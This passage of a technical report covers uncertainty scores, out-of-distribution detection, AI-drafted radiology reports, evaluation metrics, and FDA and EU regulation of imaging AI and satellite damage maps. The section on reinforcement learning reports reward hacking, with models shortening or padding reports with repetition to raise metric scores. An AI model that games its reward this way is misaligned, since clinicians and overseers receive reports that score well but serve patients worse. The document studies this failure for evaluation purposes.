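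Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. They tested 40 detectors on seven benchmarks, including photographs of skin with ink marks that were absent from the model's training images. One widely used detector was much better at detecting red ink, which resembles the reddish lesions the model is meant to find, than black ink. Most of the other detectors showed the same tendency. Many detectors tolerate differences in features that already vary widely in the training images, and the change in ink colour mostly affected such features.

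A detector's performance also depends on the task its underlying model was trained for. In a study of fetal ultrasound, *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) found that detectors recognised changes in image characteristics best when the underlying model had learned to identify the scanner. Developers want a diagnostic model's output not to depend on the scanner, but a detector that relies on that model's features may then miss a change of scanner. A separate detector would avoid this problem but add another model to maintain.

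In satellite imagery, unfamiliar inputs include cloud, haze and unseen terrain. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim and Tadesse, 2024) describes a method that starts with a trained model, some familiar images and a batch of new ones. It uses the model's internal activity to sort the new images into probably familiar and probably unfamiliar, then trains a small classifier on the two groups. The sorting was nearly as good as possible in 13 of 17 set-ups, which used xBD and a collection of land-cover images. Analysts could use such a method to find regions that need local labels, but not to measure how accurate the damage map is there.

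### What people do with an uncertainty score

Showing users the uncertainty is less drastic than withholding an answer. Several studies have measured whether showing it increases trust, which is a questionable goal when some answers are wrong. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians rated the AI's outlines on MRI scans. With uncertainty information, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Neither figure measures whether the physicians still caught the errors, and faster reviews are an improvement only if they did. Pharmacists in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* also came to trust a pill-recognition tool more when it displayed an uncertainty plot.

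*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reports a small study in which five experts saw a model's predictions on blood-cell images along with uncertainty scores. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. In some of these cases the uncertainty score was low, so it gave them no reason to object. The study is too small to measure over-reliance on AI precisely, but it shows that displaying an uncertainty score doesn't prevent it.

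Conformal sets have better evidence behind them. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomised trial in which some participants got sets that grew when the model was less certain and others got sets of a fixed size. Both kinds contained the right answer equally often, but people were more accurate with the varying sets. The tasks were not medical. A clinician may find a set harder to use because it doesn't show which answer is more likely. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that there is no well-defined best way for a person to act on a conformal set.

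The benefit can also be uneven. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) reports an experiment in which sets improved people's accuracy less for older people than for other groups. Sets with a separate guarantee for each group, the remedy described above for mud-brick houses, even reduced accuracy for some groups. This is likely because, where the model is weak, it can meet the guarantee only by listing more answers, and long lists don't help people much.

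### Who gets the hard cases

Most studies of selective prediction count the errors among the answers the system keeps, but patients are also affected by what happens to the cases it defers. In the breast ultrasound study, the model had misclassified 27 of the first 80 deferred patients. If radiologists also misclassified 27 of those 80, the total across all patients would stay at 94 errors, and if they misclassified 10, it would fall to 77. Nazarov and colleagues did not measure radiologists' accuracy on these patients. Under the fixed cut-off, 58% of the deferred patients had cancer, compared with 33% of all patients.

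*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports that a model for images of the digestive tract improved its accuracy from 68% to 85% when it answered only the 25% of cases in which it was most confident. Most of the improvement came from recognising normal images. The model still missed 39% of the abnormal images among the cases it answered, and experts would have to find most of the abnormalities in the other 75% of cases.

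In the Dutch screening study, passing uncertain cases to radiologists made sense, because they found more of the cancers in those cases than the AI did at the same specificity. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* did the reverse, using the AI's opinion only where the radiologist was unsure, and this raised the AUC from 0.830 to 0.843. The cases that are hard for radiologists apparently differ somewhat from those that are hard for models, so each can help the other a little.

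When an image is ambiguous, a second look may not help. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns against treating the clinician as infallible, since experts disagree and a hurried correction may be wrong. A radiologist can compare earlier scans, examine the patient or order a biopsy, but an analyst looking at a collapsed ground floor from above has the same pixels as the model. Before sending such a building to an analyst, a relief agency should arrange another source of information, such as a radar image, a street-level photograph or a phone call to someone in the town. Otherwise, it is more honest to mark the building as unknown.

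## Models that write reports or answer questions about images

The systems in the previous sections give each scan or building a score or label, and developers can send uncertain cases to a person for review. A vision-language model instead writes text about an image, such as a draft radiology report or an answer to a question. A draft report may contain a dozen statements, usually without probabilities, so a radiologist has to check them all.

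### From image to text

An image encoder first turns the picture into a sequence of number lists. A small connecting network converts these into the form that a language model uses for words, and the language model then writes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the image *v*, the instruction *q* and the tokens written so far. The probability of a whole report is the product of these steps:

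*p*(report | *v*, *q*) = *p*(*x*₁ | *v*, *q*) × *p*(*x*₂ | *v*, *q*, *x*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *v*, *q*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁).

Each word therefore depends on the earlier words as well as on the image. If most of the training reports describe a normal heart, "normal" is a likely word after "The heart size is", whatever the X-ray shows. So a model can write a fluent report that has little to do with the patient.

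A classifier for collapsed lungs can only raise a false alarm or miss a case, but a report can be wrong in more ways. *ReEvalMed* (2025) lists the six types of error that radiologists counted in ReXVal, a widely used set of marked reports. The examples here are invented:

- False finding: the draft describes pneumonia in clear lungs.
- Omission: it leaves out a fracture.
- Wrong location: it puts fluid on the right when the fluid is on the left.
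- Wrong severity: it calls a large lung collapse small.
- Invented comparison: it calls a nodule "unchanged" when there is no earlier scan.
- Omitted comparison: it leaves out that the nodule has grown since the last scan.

Models probably learn to invent comparisons with earlier scans from their training data. Radiologists often have a patient's earlier scans, so their reports contain words like "stable". A model trained to produce those reports from the current images alone learns to write the same words without any basis. *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a model that first missed fluid around both lungs. After further training it found the fluid, but it still described the heart as "enlarged but stable" without having received an earlier X-ray.

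### Answers that barely depend on the image

A model can also answer a question correctly without using the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested five vision-language models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They kept each question the same and swapped in another patient's X-ray. A correct answer should stay the same if the second patient also has the finding, and change if not.

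LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4 changed 15% of its correct answers when the truth reversed and 14% when it did not, so its changes had almost nothing to do with the finding. The other three models used the image, but they changed only 48–54% of their correct answers when the truth reversed and also changed 22–26% when it did not. A much simpler classifier that received only the image did better on both measures (60% and 18%).

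Ordinary accuracy figures would have hidden much of this. A language model that received no images answered 55.3% of the questions correctly, a higher score than two of the five vision-language models. On a group of questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% by nearly always answering yes. In a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%. The models were also no more confident when a correct answer depended on the part of the X-ray that showed the disease, so a confidence cut-off would probably not catch answers that did not depend on that part.

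All these models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so the audit does not measure the strongest commercial systems. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) tested four commercial models on 60 Italian medical questions that required an image, then replaced the images with blanks. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27.9 percentage points, but the other three lost only 2.4 to 8.5 points. All four confidently described details of images they had not received. Newer models have since replaced these four, but a hospital can repeat both tests on any product it is considering.

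### Training on reports, then on scores

Developers first train a model on pairs of images and radiologists' reports, adjusting it to make each word of the real report more likely. This supervised stage teaches the model what reports look like, but it does not weight mistakes by their consequences for the patient. For example, dropping "no" from "no pneumothorax" is a one-word error, but it reverses the finding.

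Developers can then train the model on comparisons between whole reports. Ideally, radiologists would read several drafts and choose the best, but Hein and colleagues considered this too expensive at scale. Instead, they had a model write four reports for each X-ray and scored them automatically against the radiologist's original report. They then trained the model to make the highest-scoring report more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one. These scores are only a proxy for clinicians' preferences, because they reward agreement with one past report.

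Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new reports and learns from their scores. They began with a general model, Qwen3-VL, and trained it on more than a million image-text pairs to produce a chest X-ray model called RadVLM. The reinforcement stage then worked like this:

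1. RadVLM writes eight reports for the same X-ray.
2. A program scores each one against the radiologist's report using RadCliQ, which combines several measures of similarity in wording and findings. A lower RadCliQ is better, so the reward is its negative.
3. The program subtracts the average reward of the eight reports and divides by their standard deviation. The result is each report's "advantage".
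4. Training makes the words in above-average reports more likely and those in below-average reports less likely. A limit on each update and a penalty for drifting from the starting model keep the changes small.
5. The process repeats for 300 rounds of 512 X-rays.

For example, if there were only four reports, with rewards of −0.7, −0.9, −1.1 and −1.3, their advantages would be 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training therefore reinforces even a bad report if the others for that X-ray are worse.

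The researchers repeated the training with other rewards. In this table, CheXbert measures agreement on 14 labels such as "fracture", RadGraph measures agreement on findings and how they relate, and GREEN is a score assigned by a language model. Higher is better for all three.

| Reward used in training | CheXbert | RadGraph | GREEN | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised stage only) | 49.0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
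| RadCliQ | 57.0 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | 56.5 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU (word overlap) | 56.0 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 209 |
| RadGraph | 34.1 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 93 |

The RadCliQ result is encouraging because the GREEN score improved even though it was not part of the reward and the reports became shorter. The gain was smaller when all 14 CheXbert labels counted equally, regardless of how rare they were. That score rose from 30.5 to 33.4, while an older model, LLaVA-Rad, has a reported score of 39.2. Having the model write out its reasoning first made little difference.

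### Raising the score without improving the report

The last row of the table shows reward hacking, where training raises the score but not the quality the score is supposed to measure. The model trained on RadGraph wrote reports less than half as long as before, presumably keeping the statements most likely to match, and its label accuracy fell sharply.

RadGraph can also score nonsense above a sensible report. *REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) compared two draft reports for a healthy chest. The sensible draft scored 0.50 on RadGraph, while a string of repeated keywords beginning "lungs lungs clear clear" scored 0.75. BLEU, which counts matching sequences of words, scored the sensible draft higher (0.167 versus 0.029).

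A language model used as a judge has a different weakness, in that it can reward repetition. When Hein and colleagues trained a model on GREEN's preferences, the average report grew from 56 words to 140, mostly through repetition. GREEN's score is the number of matched findings divided by the total of matched findings and significant errors. A report with three matches and two errors scores 3/5, or 0.60. If it repeats the three correct statements and the judge counts them again, it scores 6/8, or 0.75, even though it still has the same two errors.

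To correct for length, Hein and colleagues divided a report's GREEN score by the ratio of its length to that of the radiologist's report, but only when the report was longer than the radiologist's. If the five original statements were equally long and together matched the length of the radiologist's report, the padded version would be 1.6 times as long and would score 0.47. When the researchers used this corrected score to choose among their trained models, the best model from the same training method wrote reports averaging 69 words.

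Researchers have not settled on what to reward instead. Guo and colleagues found that rewarding correct disease labels made training collapse early, so they rewarded BLEU scores, and label accuracy still rose from 0.474 to 0.506. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) succeeded with label rewards by applying them first and rewarding wording later. Label accuracy was 0.516 with this order, only slightly above the 0.510 reached when the two rewards were mixed from the start. For CT reports, *Astra* (2026) describes rule-based rewards as more stable than rewards that depend on another model, one of which showed signs of reward hacking.

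Reinforcement learning can also weaken a model's use of the image. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model trained this way on text alone kept 81% of its accuracy on radiology questions when the images were blank. Training with images did not prevent the problem. The share of answers that stayed the same when the images were shuffled rose from 57% before that training to 71% after it. A developer who uses reinforcement learning should repeat the swap test after training.

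### Scoring a report

Because of these problems, the choice of metric matters for testing as well as training. Suppose a radiologist wrote "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." One draft reads "Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." Another reads "There is a little fluid around the left lung and no lung collapse."

Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE score the first draft higher than the second because it shares five of the original's six words, even though it puts the fluid on the wrong side. CheXbert gives the first draft a perfect score because its 14 labels do not record left or right. RadGraph can capture the side because it also extracts locations. A language model can in principle recognise that the first draft has the wrong side and that the second means the same as the original.

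Researchers judge these metrics by how well they agree with radiologists who count errors. For ReXVal, six radiologists each marked errors in 50 sets of reports, with four candidates per set, and classed each error as clinically significant or insignificant. *RadEval* (2025) reports a similar comparison, in which GREEN was the most reliable single metric for clinically significant errors. When all the reports were pooled, BLEU, ROUGE and RadGraph had no statistically significant relationship with the radiologists' counts, and reports with higher CheXbert scores tended to have more errors.

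Metrics rank differently on different tests. *RadOT-Eval* (2026) introduces a metric that matches structured evidence from the two reports, and compares this metric with others on a different set of marked reports. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with radiologists' error counts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Metric | All errors | Significant errors | Insignificant errors |
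|---|---|---|---|
| RadOT-Eval | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| GREEN | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| CheXbert | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.18 or less |

Here CheXbert did almost as well as GREEN on significant errors. Even RadOT-Eval's correlation of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.68) accounts for only about 30% of the variation in how the reports rank.

Correlations pooled across cases can also mislead. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) points out that reports with more findings offer more chances for error. A metric could therefore correlate with radiologists' judgments partly because it separates complicated cases from simple ones, which doesn't help anyone choose between two draft reports on the same case. When *RadEval* compared reports within the same case, BLEU was among the best metrics for significant errors, although it had shown no significant relationship in the pooled data.

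Language-model judges depend on their instructions as well. The GREEN prompt reproduced in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) contains instructions that contradict each other. The judge must count missing and false findings, but must also "Evaluate only the findings that appear in both reports," which excludes missing findings because they appear in only one. Newer judges are easier to check. *RadMatch* (2026) describes one that splits both reports into individual findings and marks each as correct, partly correct, incorrect, missing or spurious. *CRIMSON* (2026) weights errors by severity and includes a test of 30 hand-picked cases, which a metric passes if it ranks the drafts in the same order as three chest radiologists did.

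Researchers used metrics to pick ReXVal's candidate reports, so the reports may not contain the mistakes that current drafting models make. The radiologists also counted the errors without explaining them. Before relying on a drafting tool, a hospital should have its own radiologists count the significant errors in a random sample of drafts. If 10% of drafts contain a significant error, checking 200 gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

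### Report drafting in late 2026

Radiologists already use AI-drafted reports on a large scale, but most of the published figures come from companies. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, gave figures based on eight million reports in an interview with Hall (2026), *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*. She said the drafts made radiologists 20% more efficient with CT and about 31% more efficient with X-rays. If efficiency means reports per hour, the time per report fell by about 17% for CT and 24% for X-rays. Neither figure shows whether the final reports were as accurate as before.

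HOPPR's Presto, on sale since June, drafts reports by putting findings from separate detection models, chosen by the radiology practice, into the radiologist's usual template, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026). A radiologist can therefore compare a doubtful sentence with the detection model's output, but a draft can omit whatever the chosen models were not built to find.

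The US FDA has granted two report-drafting tools its breakthrough designation, which gives a company closer contact with the agency and priority in review but does not clear the device for marketing. Aidoc announced in June that First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports, had received the designation (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The tool was still in development at the time, and Aidoc intended it to cover more than 100 findings (Reuter, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, 2026).

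Harrison.ai announced the second designation in late November. Its tool also uses the patient's earlier images and reports, so it can base its comparisons on them. The company's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), states that the FDA has not cleared or approved the tool, and that only 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation.

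Harrison.ai also reports that drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. In a separate internal test, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. To weigh that benefit, a hospital would need to know how many false findings the drafts contained and how often radiologists accepted those findings.

The September clearance of DeepHealth's Chest XRay covered detecting and locating abnormalities (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*), but not drafting reports.

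### Questions about satellite images

For satellite images, vision-language models could let a relief coordinator ask in plain language how many homes a storm destroyed, without anyone training a model for that question. *HASTE* mentions a system that did a simpler task, distinguishing buildings from background, with 93% accuracy and no task-specific training, but says it is an open question whether such models can reliably assess detailed damage.

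*DisasterInsight* (2026) tested vision-language models on 15 types of task using images from xBD. The models did better at recognising visible damage than at counting, identifying a building's use, or writing reports grounded in the image. Additional training on such tasks helped but did not eliminate the difference.

More recent models still have difficulty counting. *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system called SIREN and compared it with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on images from 15 disasters. SIREN locates each building and road, uses trained classifiers to predict properties such as damage, and then runs a short program that selects and counts the relevant ones. Its average error in counting destroyed homes was 0.37 buildings per pair of before-and-after images, compared with 0.49 for Claude. Claude still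 did better than four satellite models that the researchers had trained specifically to count destroyed homes.

The systems differed far more in speed. Answering eight questions about 100 square kilometres would take SIREN about 1.6 minutes, Claude about an hour and a half and GPT about four hours. SIREN's answers are also easier to check, because an analyst can look at the buildings it counted.

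The comparison favours SIREN in some ways. SIREN had learned from labelled disaster images, whereas the two general models received only instructions. The researchers also wrote SIREN's programs themselves, so they did not test whether it could interpret a coordinator's question correctly. On three new disasters, they compared SIREN only with the satellite models, so it is unknown how the general models would do there.

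An agency can use a version of the swap test to check whether a general model reports damage that isn't there. An analyst gives the model the "before" image twice, so the correct number of newly destroyed buildings is zero.

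## What must be approved and disclosed before release

In the United States, the FDA must review software that flags bleeds on head CTs before a company can sell it, but a relief agency can usually publish a damage map without asking any regulator. The FDA's review also produces much of the public information about a medical product, so the two fields differ in disclosure as well as approval.

### Clearance by comparison

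The FDA divides medical devices into three classes, with the strictest rules for class III. Most imaging AI is in class II and reaches the market through a premarket notification, known as a 510(k). Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026, 84 of them through a 510(k). The other two went through De Novo, a route for devices with nothing comparable on the market.

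A company filing a 510(k) doesn't have to show that patients do better with its product. It has to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. According to the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018), reviewers work through up to four questions:

1. Does the new device have the same intended use as the predicate? If not, it is not equivalent.
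2. Does it have the same technological characteristics? If so, it is equivalent.
3. If the technology differs, does the difference raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, the device is not equivalent.
4. If not, do the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

"Intended use" here means the device's general purpose, which is broader than its meaning in the detailed statements described earlier. A different disease or patient group doesn't necessarily count as a new use. For example, a head-CT tool for children might be able to cite an adult tool as its predicate, although reviewers could still ask for results from children.

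According to the same guidance, companies do not typically include clinical data in a 510(k). Imaging AI often has to meet a higher standard because class II devices are also subject to "special controls", which are extra requirements for their type of device. For some detection and diagnosis tools, these include evidence that people read scans better with the software than without it. Companies usually collect this evidence in a multi-reader multi-case study, in which several radiologists read the same stored scans with and without the tool.

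Once the FDA has cleared a product, the next company can use it as a predicate. Reviewers don't require the two products to have identical benefits and risks, so small losses in performance could add up. If each of five successive products had a sensitivity two percentage points below its predicate's, and reviewers accepted the difference each time, the fifth would be ten points below the original.

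### Approving updates in advance

A company that significantly changes a cleared model normally has to file a new 510(k). This discourages it from retraining the model, even when retraining would help. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve specified later changes together with the original device. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for manufacturers, explains the three parts of a plan. For the imaginary head-CT tool, which accepts scans from scanner models A and B, they might read:

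- Description of modifications: the company will retrain the model so that it also accepts scans from scanner model C.
- Modification protocol: the company will test the new version on 300 scans with bleeds and 1,000 without, all from model C at hospitals that supplied no training data. It will release the version only if the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity lies entirely above 88%. It will email every customer 30 days beforehand.
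- Impact assessment: retraining could make the tool worse on models A and B, so the company will repeat the original tests on those too.

If the new version passes, the company can release it without going back to the FDA. If it fails, or if the company changes the test, it will probably need a new submission. The FDA gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers using a dye-like drug. The plan allows faster detection as long as accuracy does not fall below a set level. The company can release a retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate, but a version for a different dose of the drug needs a new submission because the plan did not include it.

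Changes made under a plan must stay within the device's intended use and, in general, its approved patient group. If the original clearance covered all adults, a company could use a plan to improve results for patients over 80, but it would generally need a new submission to extend the tool to children. A later product must match the predicate as it was before any changes under the predicate's plan, which gives reviewers a fixed point of comparison.

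A hospital that tested version 1 of a device needs to know when version 2 arrives. The FDA recommends that the labelling describe each change and the device's current performance, and that the public summary list the planned changes and the tests they must pass. The change plans themselves are optional.

The FDA reissued its final guidance on change plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft marked "Not for implementation". An earlier FDA priority list put this draft in the second tier, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is now a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

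Rules for report-drafting tools are at an earlier stage. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, test the devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

### The Harrison.ai petition

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes one of the report-drafting tools in the previous section, asked the FDA to let established manufacturers skip some 510(k) reviews. The petition, described in a Federal Register notice (2025), covered software that marks suspicious areas on scans, helps diagnose suspected cancers, or does both, as well as triage software that moves urgent scans up the reporting list.

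A company with one cleared triage product could have released further triage products without a new 510(k). For the other three types, clearance for a product of any one type would have let the company release products of all three without a new 510(k). For example, a company with clearance for software that marks areas on chest X-rays could have released software for assessing breast lesions without FDA review of the new model. In return, companies would have had to monitor their products after release, give users more information and arrange training. The existing special controls would still have applied.

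Harrison.ai mainly argued that the review keeps useful products from American patients. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the company argued in its petition that manufacturers often cut their products down for the US market. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, its reply to the petition's eventual refusal, the company contrasts these reduced versions with products used abroad that check a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings. It says AI assists in about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks and cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033.

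The company would profit from the change, though that does not make its argument wrong. The weaker part of the argument is its assumption that making products available benefits patients. All seven products in the Sheffield comparison were on sale in Europe, and the least sensitive found 21% of the visible lung cancers.

Most of the 48 public comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America, or RSNA (2026), argued that a company's success with mammograms is poor evidence that its next product will work for lung nodules, since the patients, images and likely errors all differ. It added that radiology AI can fail silently, through a missed finding or a delayed diagnosis, whereas a conventional device might visibly break. RSNA wanted the FDA to require companies to have change control plans and to keep old versions available, so that hospitals could trace a sudden change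 in results.

The American College of Radiology (2026) focused on who would do the checking instead. US radiology practices receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. Large hospitals might do this work anyway, but small practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances. The college did not reject every exemption, but it listed conditions for any the FDA granted, including mandatory participation in an independent national registry that compares performance between sites.

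The law treats a petition of this kind as granted if the FDA doesn't respond within 180 days. The agency refused it on 1 April 2026, with about three weeks left. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, describes its reasons:

- A clearance shows that one product is equivalent to one predicate. It does not show that the company will develop the next product well, or even use the same process.
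- Detection and diagnosis software need different tests, so experience with one does not establish competence with the other.
- Over several years, the FDA had put on hold every submission that it later cleared under one product code. The reasons in each case included problems with the performance tests or their results, although many of the companies already had a similar clearance.
- Manufacturers would have assessed the risks and chosen the follow-up themselves, and the FDA would have had no mechanism for evaluating their individual plans.
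- Users can't reliably detect a fault before it harms someone. When software flags a screening mammogram, a doctor often needs a biopsy to find out whether the flag was right.

The last reason matters legally because, when the FDA decides on an exemption, it considers whether users would readily detect a harmful change. A rough calculation supports the agency. A radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, with 6 cancers per 1,000, sees about 30 cancers. If the software's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would miss three more of them, and the radiologist might not learn of those three for a year or two.

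The record of holds is harder to interpret. The FDA thinks it shows that review catches problems even at experienced companies, while Harrison.ai takes it as a sign that the evidence requirements should be reexamined. Both could be partly right. A breakdown of the holds by reason would help show whether, for example, products missed too many cancers or their makers and reviewers disagreed about study design.

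The FDA suggested change control plans as an alternative. These plans would help a company improve an existing product, but they don't reduce the evidence it needs to launch a much broader one, which is Harrison.ai's complaint. Harrison.ai would like tests of the software alone to replace many reader studies. The American College of Radiology is open to this for tools used only by people qualified to read the scans unaided. Testing would be cheaper, but a test of the software alone can't show whether radiologists accept its mistakes.

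### Two sets of rules in Europe

In the European Union, medical AI must first comply with the Medical Device Regulation. For all but the lowest-risk software, a government-designated organisation called a notified body checks the manufacturer's evidence and quality system. If the product passes, the manufacturer can add the CE mark.

The EU's AI Act will add a second set of requirements. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is "high-risk" if it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by certain other EU laws and that product needs an outside assessment. Most imaging AI meets both conditions. Three articles cover much of the ground of the earlier sections:

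- Article 9 (risk management) requires the manufacturer to identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and to test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. The manufacturer must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18.
- Article 13 (information for users) requires instructions that give the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.
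- Article 14 (human oversight) requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance, overrule the output and stop the system.

For the adult head-CT tool that did not assess a child's scan, a line about age in the manual would partly satisfy Article 13. Articles 9 and 14 give the manufacturer a reason to do more, such as displaying "not assessed" on children's scans. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

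Much of this overlaps with device law, so manufacturers may combine the paperwork and tests. Industry groups wanted device law alone to govern medical AI. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, lawmakers rejected this in their May 2026 agreement but gave the European Commission power to limit AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones. Until the Commission uses that power, manufacturers will have to comply with both. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework.

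The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and has been in force since 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. It delays the high-risk obligations for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Until then, most requirements for these devices will come from medical device law.

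Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The MHRA enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which cover medical AI, and suppliers can also sell many products with a CE mark. Hospitals in England still need the safety case described earlier. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that British and American officials discussed better-suited rules for generative AI at a conference in October.

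### What a useful disclosure contains

A model card is a short, standard description of an AI system, often compared to the nutrition label on food. The Coalition for Health AI, a US group of health systems, companies and researchers, publishes a model card template for medical products. The table below uses a simplified version of the template's headings, with invented entries. The second column shows that the same headings work for a damage map.

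| | Head-CT triage tool | Damage map |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Version 2.1, FDA-cleared | Version 3, 40 hours after the earthquake; no approval needed |
| Use and users | Radiologists use it to read likely bleeds first | Search coordinators use it to choose which streets to visit first |
| Out of scope | Patients under 18; scans with contrast dye | Declaring buildings safe; settling compensation claims |
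| Training data | 48,000 scans from six US hospitals | 600 buildings labelled by one analyst |
| Test data | 400 scans with bleeds and 1,600 without, from two other hospitals | Random sample of 400 buildings, checked on the same satellite image |
| Results | Sensitivity 92% (89–95%), specificity 90% (89–91%) | Recall 67% (58–76%), precision 80% (74–86%) |
| Results by group | Sensitivity 94% under age 80, 84% (76–93%) at 80 and over | Not measured; too few checks per neighbourhood |
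| Known failures | Misses some small bleeds | Misses crushed ground floors under intact roofs |
| Updates | Change plan covers scanner model C; customers get 30 days' notice | New version after each new image; old versions stay online |

The entry "not measured" is useful because readers could take a blank to mean that the developer found no difference between neighbourhoods. The row on test data is also useful, because a coordinator who reads that the checkers used the same satellite image will know that the 67% leaves out damage that cannot be seen from above.

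For most American products, the nearest public equivalent is the 510(k) summary. In it, the company must name the predicate, describe the device and its intended use, compare the technology and summarise the tests it relied on. The rules do not specifically require the make-up of the training data, results by age or sex, or known failures, so a company can leave out several rows of the table. The American College of Radiology calls these summaries the main public source on a device's performance and limits, and bases its own catalogue of products on them. It also worried about the petition because exempted products would have had no summary.

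European law requires less public disclosure. Device law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, which leaves out most imaging software. Article 13 of the AI Act will require manufacturers to give instructions to the organisations that use their systems, but not to publish them.

### What the summaries leave out

Windecker and colleagues (2025) examined the public records of 903 AI devices on the FDA's list, about three-quarters of them in radiology. They found a clinical performance study reported for 505 devices (55.9%) and an explicit statement that there had been none for 218 (24.1%). For the other 180, the records did not make clear whether there had been a study. Of the 505 devices with a study, 145 (28.7%) had results by sex and 117 (23.2%) had studies that addressed age groups.

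An earlier review of 692 devices by Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) found larger gaps. Public documents reported the age of test participants for fewer than one in five devices, and their race or ethnicity for 3.6%.

These audits measure what companies disclosed publicly, and the FDA may have received more. Some of the listed products only sharpen images or measure organs, and a technical test may be enough for those. But a hospital with many patients over 80 can't tell from most of these documents whether a product works for that age group. It is most likely to get the missing information if it asks before signing the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale. The American College of Radiology has proposed putting a model card for each exempted device in one public place, which would save hospitals from having to ask separately. This would make sense for cleared devices too.

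### Which rules cover a satellite map

Most existing rules for satellite mapping govern the satellites rather than the accuracy of the maps. A private company needs a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to operate an imaging satellite from the United States. Since 2020, the lightest conditions have applied to satellites whose images resemble those already available elsewhere. For more advanced satellites, the government can order the company to limit what it collects or distributes when national security is at stake. The licence conditions do not cover the accuracy of the models that buyers run on the images, such as a model an agency uses to find destroyed homes.

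Export law has occasionally applied to the software. In January 2020 the US Commerce Department introduced a temporary control on certain programs that let a user mark objects in satellite images and train a neural network to find more of them. HASTE works similarly, but the control covered only programs with a specific set of features, and US export rules generally exempt code that anyone can download.

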